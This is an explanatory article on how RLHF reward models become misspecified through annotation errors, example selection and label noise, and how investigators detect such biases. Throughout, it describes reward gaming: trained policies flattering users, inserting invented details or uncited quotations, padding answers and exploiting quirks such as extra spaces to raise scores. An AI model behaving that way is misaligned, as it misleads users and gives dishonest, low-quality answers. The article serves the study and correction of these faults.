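# Why learned rewards go wrong: annotation errors and the choice of examples for human feedback

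## How a reward is learned from human labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards qualities that people recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. People compare samples of a model's output and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score any output, and the language model then trains to produce outputs with high scores. The method became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw predictor of web text into a usable assistant. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program's check of the answer as the reward. Most other writing can't be checked this way, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as the stage that deals with style and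 with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

The reward model's score is an estimate of the *true reward*, the judgement that the model ought to reproduce, such as that of a careful evaluator who knows the subject. *Reward misspecification* means that the reward model ranks some outputs differently from the true reward. For example, it might score a smooth summary with the wrong date above a plain summary with the right one. Because training raises the score even where the score is wrong, smooth summaries with wrong dates would then become more common.

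### From prompts to labels

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy, which is the text generator being trained. Collecting feedback involves many smaller decisions, and errors can occur in any of them.

Developers begin with prompts, the requests that the model will answer. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, while Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. If the prompts leave out a kind of request, the labels won't cover it either. For example, a reward model trained only on short factual questions learns nothing about letters of condolence.

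The model then writes two or more responses to each prompt. Lambert explains that the usual assumption is that the best responses to label come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns. If a team uses responses from a public collection, its labels may cover only patterns that its own model never produces.

Two responses to one prompt form a preference pair. Some projects save labour by having an annotator rank several responses at once and then splitting the ranking into all its pairs. InstructGPT used between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. However, one badly misplaced response can make as many as eight of those 36 pairs wrong. Other projects pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is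 obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal but not subtler ones about truthfulness.

Someone must also choose the annotators and write their instructions. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected annotators partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgements, which builds the researchers' preferences into the data. As of 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on the effect of the instructions.

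The annotator reads both responses and picks one, often on a five- or eight-point scale that developers later reduce to "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Paying annotators per example makes the problem worse because it rewards speed.

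The two kinds of wrong label have very different effects. A *random label error* favours an output for reasons unrelated to its features. For example, a tired annotator may click the wrong button, as often against long answers as against short ones. *Systematic label errors* repeatedly favour outputs with the same feature. For example, annotators who never open an answer's references may keep choosing the answer with more of them, even if some are invented. An *annotation bias* is a tendency of this kind that annotators share.

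Agreement rates don't show whether annotators disagree because of carelessness or honest differences of taste. Casper and colleagues report that in three early projects annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons, and either cause could produce such a figure. Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels correct, since annotators can all be misled in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that earlier research on annotators found that variation in labels was structured rather than merely random, and considers changes in a rater's state during the work as another source of this variation.

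The last step is filtering. Lambert describes vendors who deliver labels in weekly batches, and teams that expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Even a sensible filter can bias the data. If a team drops every pair on which two annotators disagreed, it also drops most of the close calls. *Example selection* means all the steps that determine which prompts, responses and pairs are labeled and kept. A team that leaves out every answer above 500 words is selecting examples, even if it only wants to save reading time.

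### Fitting the score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number. To learn that number from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

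$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

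where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 1 above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 1 below, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores towards the order in the label.

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the loss never compares responses to different prompts. The formula can also be used to calculate reward differences from annotators' choices. If annotators choose the response with a certain feature in 73% of pairs that are otherwise even, the best-fitting reward gives that feature an advantage of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. It does so even if the annotators were wrong, because the loss has no term for whether they were right.

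Even correct labels do not guarantee a correct reward. Many scoring rules can fit the same finite set of pairs but score other examples differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the inferred reward as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. Casper and colleagues call this failure misgeneralisation and reserve "misspecification" for the mismatch between human values and any single reward function. The broader sense of reward misspecification covers both, which is useful to someone who has found a wrong ranking but does not yet know its cause.

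### Training against the score

With the reward model fixed, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No human judgement enters this loop. An unrestrained policy soon drifts into odd text that scores well, so most implementations as of 2026, according to Lambert, add a *KL penalty* that keeps the policy close to the one it started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

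$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its starting point. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses generated by $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so allows stronger optimisation. Lambert uses $\beta$ where Shapira and colleagues use $1/\beta$, so comparing settings between papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

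The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective then becomes a constant minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are the same. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. An actual run approaches this solution without necessarily reaching it.

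The penalty coefficient varies widely between projects. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used 0.1 for translation and noted that a project at Anthropic had used 0.001. These values correspond to $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, but they are not directly comparable because the rewards were on different scales.

*Best-of-N sampling* uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the policy's responses, multiplying each response's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does. With $N = 16$, a response with the highest reward becomes 16 times as likely to be returned, and one with the median reward becomes about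 2,000 times less likely.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses open by complimenting the user, that the compliment adds nothing of value, and that the reward model nevertheless scores it 1 point higher. Suppose too that responses with and without the compliment are otherwise alike in reward. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the weight of each complimentary response by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ relative to the others. Of every 100 responses, the 10 with a compliment now carry a weight of 73.9, and the other 90 still carry 90. The new share is

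$$\frac{0.10 \times 7.39}{0.10 \times 7.39 + 0.90} = \frac{0.739}{1.639} \approx 45\%.$$

The share of responses with the compliment would be 23% at $\beta = 1$ and 86% at $\beta = 4$. Best-of-N sampling can also raise this share. If the compliment made a response score higher than every response without one, best-of-N would return a compliment whenever at least one of the $N$ samples had it, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

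With an advantage of 1, annotators choose the compliment in 73 of 100 even pairs, and somebody would probably notice that. But the result depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the advantage, so an advantage of 0.2 leads to the same 45% at $\beta = 10$. That advantage corresponds to 55 choices in 100, which is easy to miss in a spot check of labels. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the bias either, because the same annotators labelled those pairs with the same bias.

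Real rewards vary more than a constant bonus. Shapira and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no feature becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among responses with the feature than among those without, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation this is the same as comparing average rewards, but under strong optimisation a few rare responses with extreme scores can dominate the average and even reverse the direction of the change, so comparing mean scores can miss the problem. The change also approaches zero when the starting policy almost never or almost always shows the feature. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the economics of information to reach a similar result, that RLHF improves output when the learned reward tracks true quality and can amplify the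 error when it does not.

### Where a false advantage comes from

Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation amplifies biases but does not create them. Pang and colleagues (2023) trace high rewards for undesirable text to three causes and reproduce each one in small experiments.

The first problem is misannotation, a systematic error in which annotators mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way. In the paper's example, careless annotators judging negotiation texts mark every long paragraph as effective, and the generator learns to write long paragraphs whether or not they make sense. The scheme does not include purely random label errors, although the paper's phrase "noise-induced spurious correlation" might suggest that it does. The noise it describes always falls on examples that share a feature.

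The second cause is naturally occurring *spurious correlation*, an association in the labelled data between a feature and high quality that does not hold in general. For example, if the recipes in grams in a data set happen to come from the better of two models, the reward model may learn to score grams above ounces even when every label is right. Pang and colleagues imagine a translation data set in which every sentence containing "united nations" happens to be good, and a translator that ends up putting the phrase almost everywhere, surrounded by gibberish. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in hand-written rewards, where a behaviour with no value in itself earns reward because it usually accompanies the real goal.

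The third cause is *covariate shift*, in which the policy produces outputs of a kind that is rare or absent in the labelled data. If annotators only saw replies shorter than a page, the reward model has no labels showing how to score a ten-page reply, and it may score one too low or too high. Training makes low-scoring outputs rarer and high-scoring ones more common, so the errors that remain are mostly overestimates.

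Pang and colleagues count the choice of annotators under the second cause, along with the choice of examples. Their example is a group of annotators who rate certain varieties of a language higher than others, even though the variety has no bearing on quality. Each annotator reports a sincere preference, so in one sense nobody has mislabelled anything. But the labels differ from the true reward, all in the same direction, so they are also systematic label errors. To repair such errors, it helps to know whether the same people would change their labels if they had more time and better information. Careless annotators would, but annotators with a settled preference for one dialect would give the same labels again, and only a different group of annotators would reveal the error.

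## Finding what the reward wrongly favours

The search usually starts when someone complains that the trained policy's answers have become longer, more flattering, or full of some odd phrase. That isn't yet evidence against the reward model, because the policy may have had the habit before training or may be following its instructions. To blame the reward, an investigator has to show that a particular feature raises the score and that careful judges would not have raised the score for that feature.

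### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs held out of training. This test misses any bias that annotators introduced into both the training and held-out labels, and a biased reward model can even score higher than a correct one. In the earlier example of the worthless compliment, the biased model agrees with the held-out label on 73% of otherwise even pairs. A model that reproduces the true reward agrees on about half, so a team that chooses by accuracy would pick the biased model.

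Example selection hides faults in a similar way. If a team removed every answer above 500 words before splitting the data, it can't use either half to check how the model scores a 900-word answer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, makes the general point that a held-out test from the same source measures only whether the model learned that source's preferences. Testing whether those preferences hold for other prompts and response styles requires data from a different source.

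Public benchmarks supply different prompts and labels, but they can contain shortcuts too. RewardBench 2 is a public test of reward models with six parts, and *UNMASK* (2026) searched each part for surface features that predict the label. Apologetic refusals predicted the label without exception in the safety part, and formatted headers were predictive in the factuality part. A reward model could therefore gain points on this benchmark by scoring responses on their style.

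Low accuracy on a benchmark is a good reason to worry about a reward model, but models that score well can also have strange preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that adding extra spaces between the words of a response often raised its score from Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user.

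### Collecting suspects

The easiest way to find features that the reward may wrongly favour requires only the reward model and some prompts. The investigator samples many responses to each prompt, sorts them by score and reads the top and bottom of each list. Only responses to the same prompt are compared, because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. If a feature keeps appearing near the top without making the responses better, the reward may wrongly favour it.

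Wang and colleagues had a language model do this reading. They gave it sampled responses with their rewards, and it listed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. They did not tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might then have repeated the well-known ones. They tested each suggested feature, kept those that raised the reward but made responses worse according to a second language model acting as judge, and asked for variations on them. This process turned up the extra spaces by accident. One sampled response contained a typo, so the first suggestion was spelling errors, which lowered the reward. Later variations included doubled words, which lowered it further, and then extra spacing, which raised it. With three spaces between words, the reward still rose by 0.41 on average, while the judge preferred the version with extra spaces in only 3%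 of pairs.

The same search also found a bias that matters more in practice. For questions about made-up events, the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official without a citation. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general and found that they raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.5-point gap corresponds to a 92% chance of being preferred.

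The method can miss biases. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward, the language model was much less likely to suggest the right feature if nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had it. Some biases also appear only for certain requests. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an investigator who pools all topics may miss a preference that is strong for one kind of request. Even if a reward favours triple spaces, the policy may never learn to use them, because it hardly ever writes them.

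*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another, rather than search a whole collection for patterns. The model reads a prompt and two responses and proposes behaviours that might have earned the better score, such as repeating the user's details back to them. A second model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it. The researchers then trained the explainer further, using explanations that passed both tests as the preferred examples.

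From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this procedure produced six suspects:

- padding that repeats the same content;
- polished or technical wording;
- restating the user's context;
- mentioning neighbouring topics that nobody asked about;
- more decisive wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect";
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to test, but they are still only hypotheses. Across three reward models, 41% to 48% of the explanations from the best trained explainers passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the special training. The procedure also found preferences that seem proper, such as one for answering the question directly, so someone still has to decide which preferences are faults.

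*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at OpenAI that summarises a reward model as a written marking scheme. The tool generates many schemes and keeps improving those that lead a language model judge to the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of a general population of users, the scheme described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Another reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked, preferred a page with broken buttons because of its layout. The schemes for the general population matched about 76% of held-out preferences, so they leave a good deal of the model's behaviour unexplained.

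All of these tools work from the outside. A *sparse autoencoder* looks inside: it converts a network's internal activity into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time and each ideally has a single meaning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around one. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, passed the activity there through the autoencoder, and calculated the reward as

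$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $w_i$ is a learned weight. An investigator can read off how much each active feature added to a score. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, for example, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model of about twice its size, so the readable design did not cost accuracy there.

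The feature labels need checking because GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. One rewarded feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but the passages that activated it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so the feature may also reward a stock closing line. Another drawback is that the method explains a newly trained reward model, not the one that caused the complaint. *SAFER* (2025) instead applies an autoencoder to an existing reward model and picks out the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features of this sort that raised the reward. They had less success than with their outside search, but they consider the approach worth pursuing.

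### Testing a suspect with matched pairs

A feature may be associated with higher reward without causing it, because features tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data set in which negative responses also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos will then give positive responses a higher average reward, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores. The remedy is to use a *matched pair*, which is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. A language model can produce the second version if instructed to change that feature and nothing else.

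But language models change other things anyway. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. An investigator who compares an original that has typos with a rewrite that has none will mistake the effect of the corrections for an effect of the feature.

RATE solves this by rewriting twice. The rewriter first switches the feature, and then switches it back in the new text. The investigator discards the original and compares the two rewrites, both of which have now lost their typos. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For an original without the feature, the effect is

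$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big),$$

and for an original with the feature it is

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

The average of $\delta$ over many responses estimates how much the feature itself adds to the reward. Averaging separately over originals with and without the feature is useful, because adding the feature where it was absent can have a different effect from restoring it where it was present.

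Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give the vowel an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole data set, the simpler methods gave a larger false effect as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

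The cancellation assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the change, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. Suppose a rewriter adds two sentences whenever it makes an answer more courteous and cuts two whenever it makes one less courteous. The two versions still differ in length after both rewrites, so any effect of length on the reward is attributed to courtesy. Counting the words in each version would reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues also used rewriters from three companies, since an effect that appears with all three is less likely to be specific to one rewriter. The two-way test in RewardExplainer offers some protection too, even though it rewrites only once. If rewriting raised every score by polishing the text, that would help an explanation pass the addition test but make it fail the removal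 test.

The estimated effect of length on reward can depend on the method used to measure it. In several leading reward models of the time, Reber and colleagues found that comparing averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, and they suggested that "length bias" might be mainly an artefact of the comparison. Fein and colleagues, however, report that length bias persists in more recent strong reward models. The two findings concern different models, and a longer response can contain padding in one test and extra information in another. Investigators should measure the effect of length in the reward model they are studying and state exactly what the rewriter added.

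### Skew and miscalibration

Matched pairs show what the reward model favours, but not whether it is wrong to do so. For that, people have to judge the same pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs with RATE, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and took the majority. They then calculated two rates. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority prefers that version, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

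$$\text{skew rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

The skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the version with the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often its preference differs from that of the human majority. Suppose the feature is technical jargon and an investigator has ten pairs. In the table, 1 means a preference for the version with more jargon, and the two groups of judges show two possible outcomes of the human check.

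| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Prefers jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| General readers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |

The skew rate is 80% in both cases. If the true reward is the judgement of specialists, the miscalibration rate is zero and nothing needs repair. If it is the judgement of general readers, the reward model is wrong on pairs 3 to 9, so the miscalibration rate is 70%. The two rates also differ for real features. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people usually preferred the structured answer too.

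Comparing the reward model's skew with the human skew shows the direction of the bias, but it can understate how often the model is wrong because errors in opposite directions cancel. The miscalibration rate counts both kinds of error. Among general readers, the model wrongly favours jargon in six of the ten pairs and wrongly rejects it in one. The skews therefore differ by a net five pairs, or 50 percentage points, which is less than the miscalibration rate. Even if both skews were 50%, the model and the readers could disagree on all ten pairs.

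Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, because a miscalibration rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 100 independent pairs, the margin would be about 10 points. In most of the studies by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judges could call a pair a tie, but the formula sets $h_i$ to 1 only if a majority prefers the version with the feature. A reward model that breaks a tie in favour of jargon therefore counts as wrong. The investigator may want this, since rewarding a worthless feature still changes the policy, but it is better to report ties separately.

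Neither rate measures the size of the score gap, which affects training. A feature that wins 55% of pairs by a wide margin may spread faster than one that wins 80% by a narrow margin, so the average reward difference should be reported alongside the two rates.

The human majority is also only a proxy for the true reward. If the new judges are as hurried as the original annotators, they may believe the same invented quotation, and the miscalibration rate will be misleadingly low. The new judges need the time and information that the original annotators lacked. A language model is a cheaper judge but can have biases too. In the same study, language model judges favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

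### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in a commercial product in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4, when the words became much more common.

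This time the investigators looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. If the word had simply been in fashion on the internet, its mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

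The concentration did not yet show that a reward was responsible, because the Nerdy instructions told the model to use playful language, which could by itself account for some of the goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

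That figure counts datasets rather than pairs, so it is not a skew rate and does not show how large the advantage was. The outputs were also not matched pairs. An answer with a goblin was probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to those. Rewriting each answer twice, first to replace the goblin with a plain noun and then to put it back, would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the general tone.

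OpenAI doesn't state how it built the Nerdy reward. It may have learned the reward from human labels or may have had a language model grade answers against a description of the personality. The investigation shows how to locate a fault in a reward, but it is not evidence that annotators caused this one.

Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond that personality. Once the model mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers entered the examples for later supervised training, where a model learns to imitate given text, and this could strengthen the habit further. A search of those examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and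 pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

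## Random mistakes in the labels

Random label errors, such as a tired annotator's wrong clicks, often do less harm than one might expect, because they weaken the learned reward without biasing it towards a particular feature. This holds only if the error rate is the same for every kind of pair, and some pairs are much harder to judge than others.

### What independent flips do

Suppose that careful judges prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that chance then reverses a share $e$ of all labels, whatever the pair. A label favours A either because a judge preferred A and the label survived, or because a judge preferred B and the label flipped. The observed preference rate is therefore

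$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed rate is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below one half, flips pull every rate towards 50% but leave it on the same side, so the order of the two responses does not change. Flips also shrink false advantages. With 20% flips, the worthless compliment's advantage of 0.2 would drop to about 0.12. Uniform random error is therefore an unlikely cause if matched pairs show a large and consistent advantage for a worthless feature.

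Random label errors shrink wide reward gaps the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, no learned gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, so a disastrous answer and a poor one end up with similar scores. A developer can partly compensate for the weaker reward by optimising harder, since the outcome depends on the product of the optimisation strength $\beta$ and the gap.

Making up for the lost precision takes more labels. To tell a 60% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 100 labels. With 20% flips, the 60% becomes 56%, and the same test takes about 280. In general, a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 6 at 30% flips and 25 at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs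 without a separate reward model. With $n$ pairs and $d$ adjustable parameters, the error of the paper's corrected version of DPO is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$.

### Experiments with injected errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at 25% for narrow gaps and at a somewhat lower percentage for wide ones, which roughly agrees with these results.

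Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few teams would notice, and the smaller model still ordered more than 61% of test pairs correctly when 30% were flipped. This may be why earlier work cited by Wu described reward models as robust to random flips below 30% or 40%. Individual rankings were less stable. Flipping 10% of the labels changed the order of 11% of test pairs, and flipping 30% changed the order of 20%.

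The correlation between reward and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped, even though the flips did not favour long responses. This is plausibly because length is easier to learn than quality, so it accounts for more of the score when the labels are noisier. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that random error can make an existing length bias more prominent.

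Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Choosing responses with the model trained on 50% of the labels flipped was no better than choosing at random, yet that model's own scores for the chosen responses rose steadily with N. Wu measured quality using the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment did not measure any bias in those labels.

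Flipped labels can harm the policy more than held-out accuracy would suggest. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to train 1.5-billion-parameter policies on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by a language model, with some of the labels flipped. They compared each policy with one trained on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The judge was a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series, which may have had its own biases, but the decline was steady across three runs at each flip rate.

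Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted graded labels instead. Their annotators had used a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and their reward model learned the boundaries between the grades along with the scores. In one series of tests they moved 25% to 100% of the labels up or down by one grade, and in another they replaced the same shares with random grades. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test on which guessing scores about 50%.

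| Labels corrupted | Moved one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The first kind of noise shifted labels up and down equally often, although the paper calls it systematic. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it, so it is no great surprise that this noise did little harm. Random replacement is also milder than it sounds, because only three of the seven grades point the wrong way. Replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of all labels, and replacing 75% reverses about 32%. The results fit the derivation, with accuracy declining slowly while correct labels outnumber reversed ones and collapsing when no signal is left.

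### When some pairs are harder to judge

All of this assumes that every pair has the same chance of having its label flipped. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead models the chance of a correct label as depending on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the responses. For example, annotators can usually tell which of two answers reads better but may have to guess which one has the right date.

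Unequal error rates can make a reward model favour the wrong text even if no annotator is biased towards it. For example, annotators might guess on most pairs that differ in accuracy, and so mislabel 40% of them, but mislabel only 5% of pairs that differ in style.

| | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judges prefer the better version | 95% | 75% |
| True reward gap | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Wrong labels | 40% | 5% |
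| Labels that favour the better version | 59% | 72.5% |
| Learned reward gap | 0.36 | 0.97 |

If the two advantages add up, a plain accurate answer should beat a stylish inaccurate one by 1.85 points. The learned reward instead scores the stylish one 0.61 points higher. Both flip rates are below one half, and the reward model still ranks two answers correctly when they differ only in accuracy or only in style. The error appears only when one answer is more accurate and the other more stylish, so an investigator should test such pairs.

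A low average flip rate can also hide a group of pairs with a rate above one half. If annotators mislabel 60% of pairs in which one answer contains a subtle arithmetical slip, a 90% true preference for the correct answer becomes an observed 42%, and the learned reward favours the answer with the slip. Collecting more labels of the same kind reinforces this error, because the mistakes push the reward towards the wrong answer.

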